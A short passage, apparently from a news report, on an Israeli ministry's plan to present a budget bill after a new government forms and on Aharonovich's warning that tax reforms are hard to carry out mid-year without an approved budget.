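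The ministry intended to present that bill once a new government was sworn in. Aharonovich thought that if a government formed in December, the Knesset could approve a budget by March 2027. He warned that several of the tax reforms would be difficult to carry out without an approved budget, especially mid-year.
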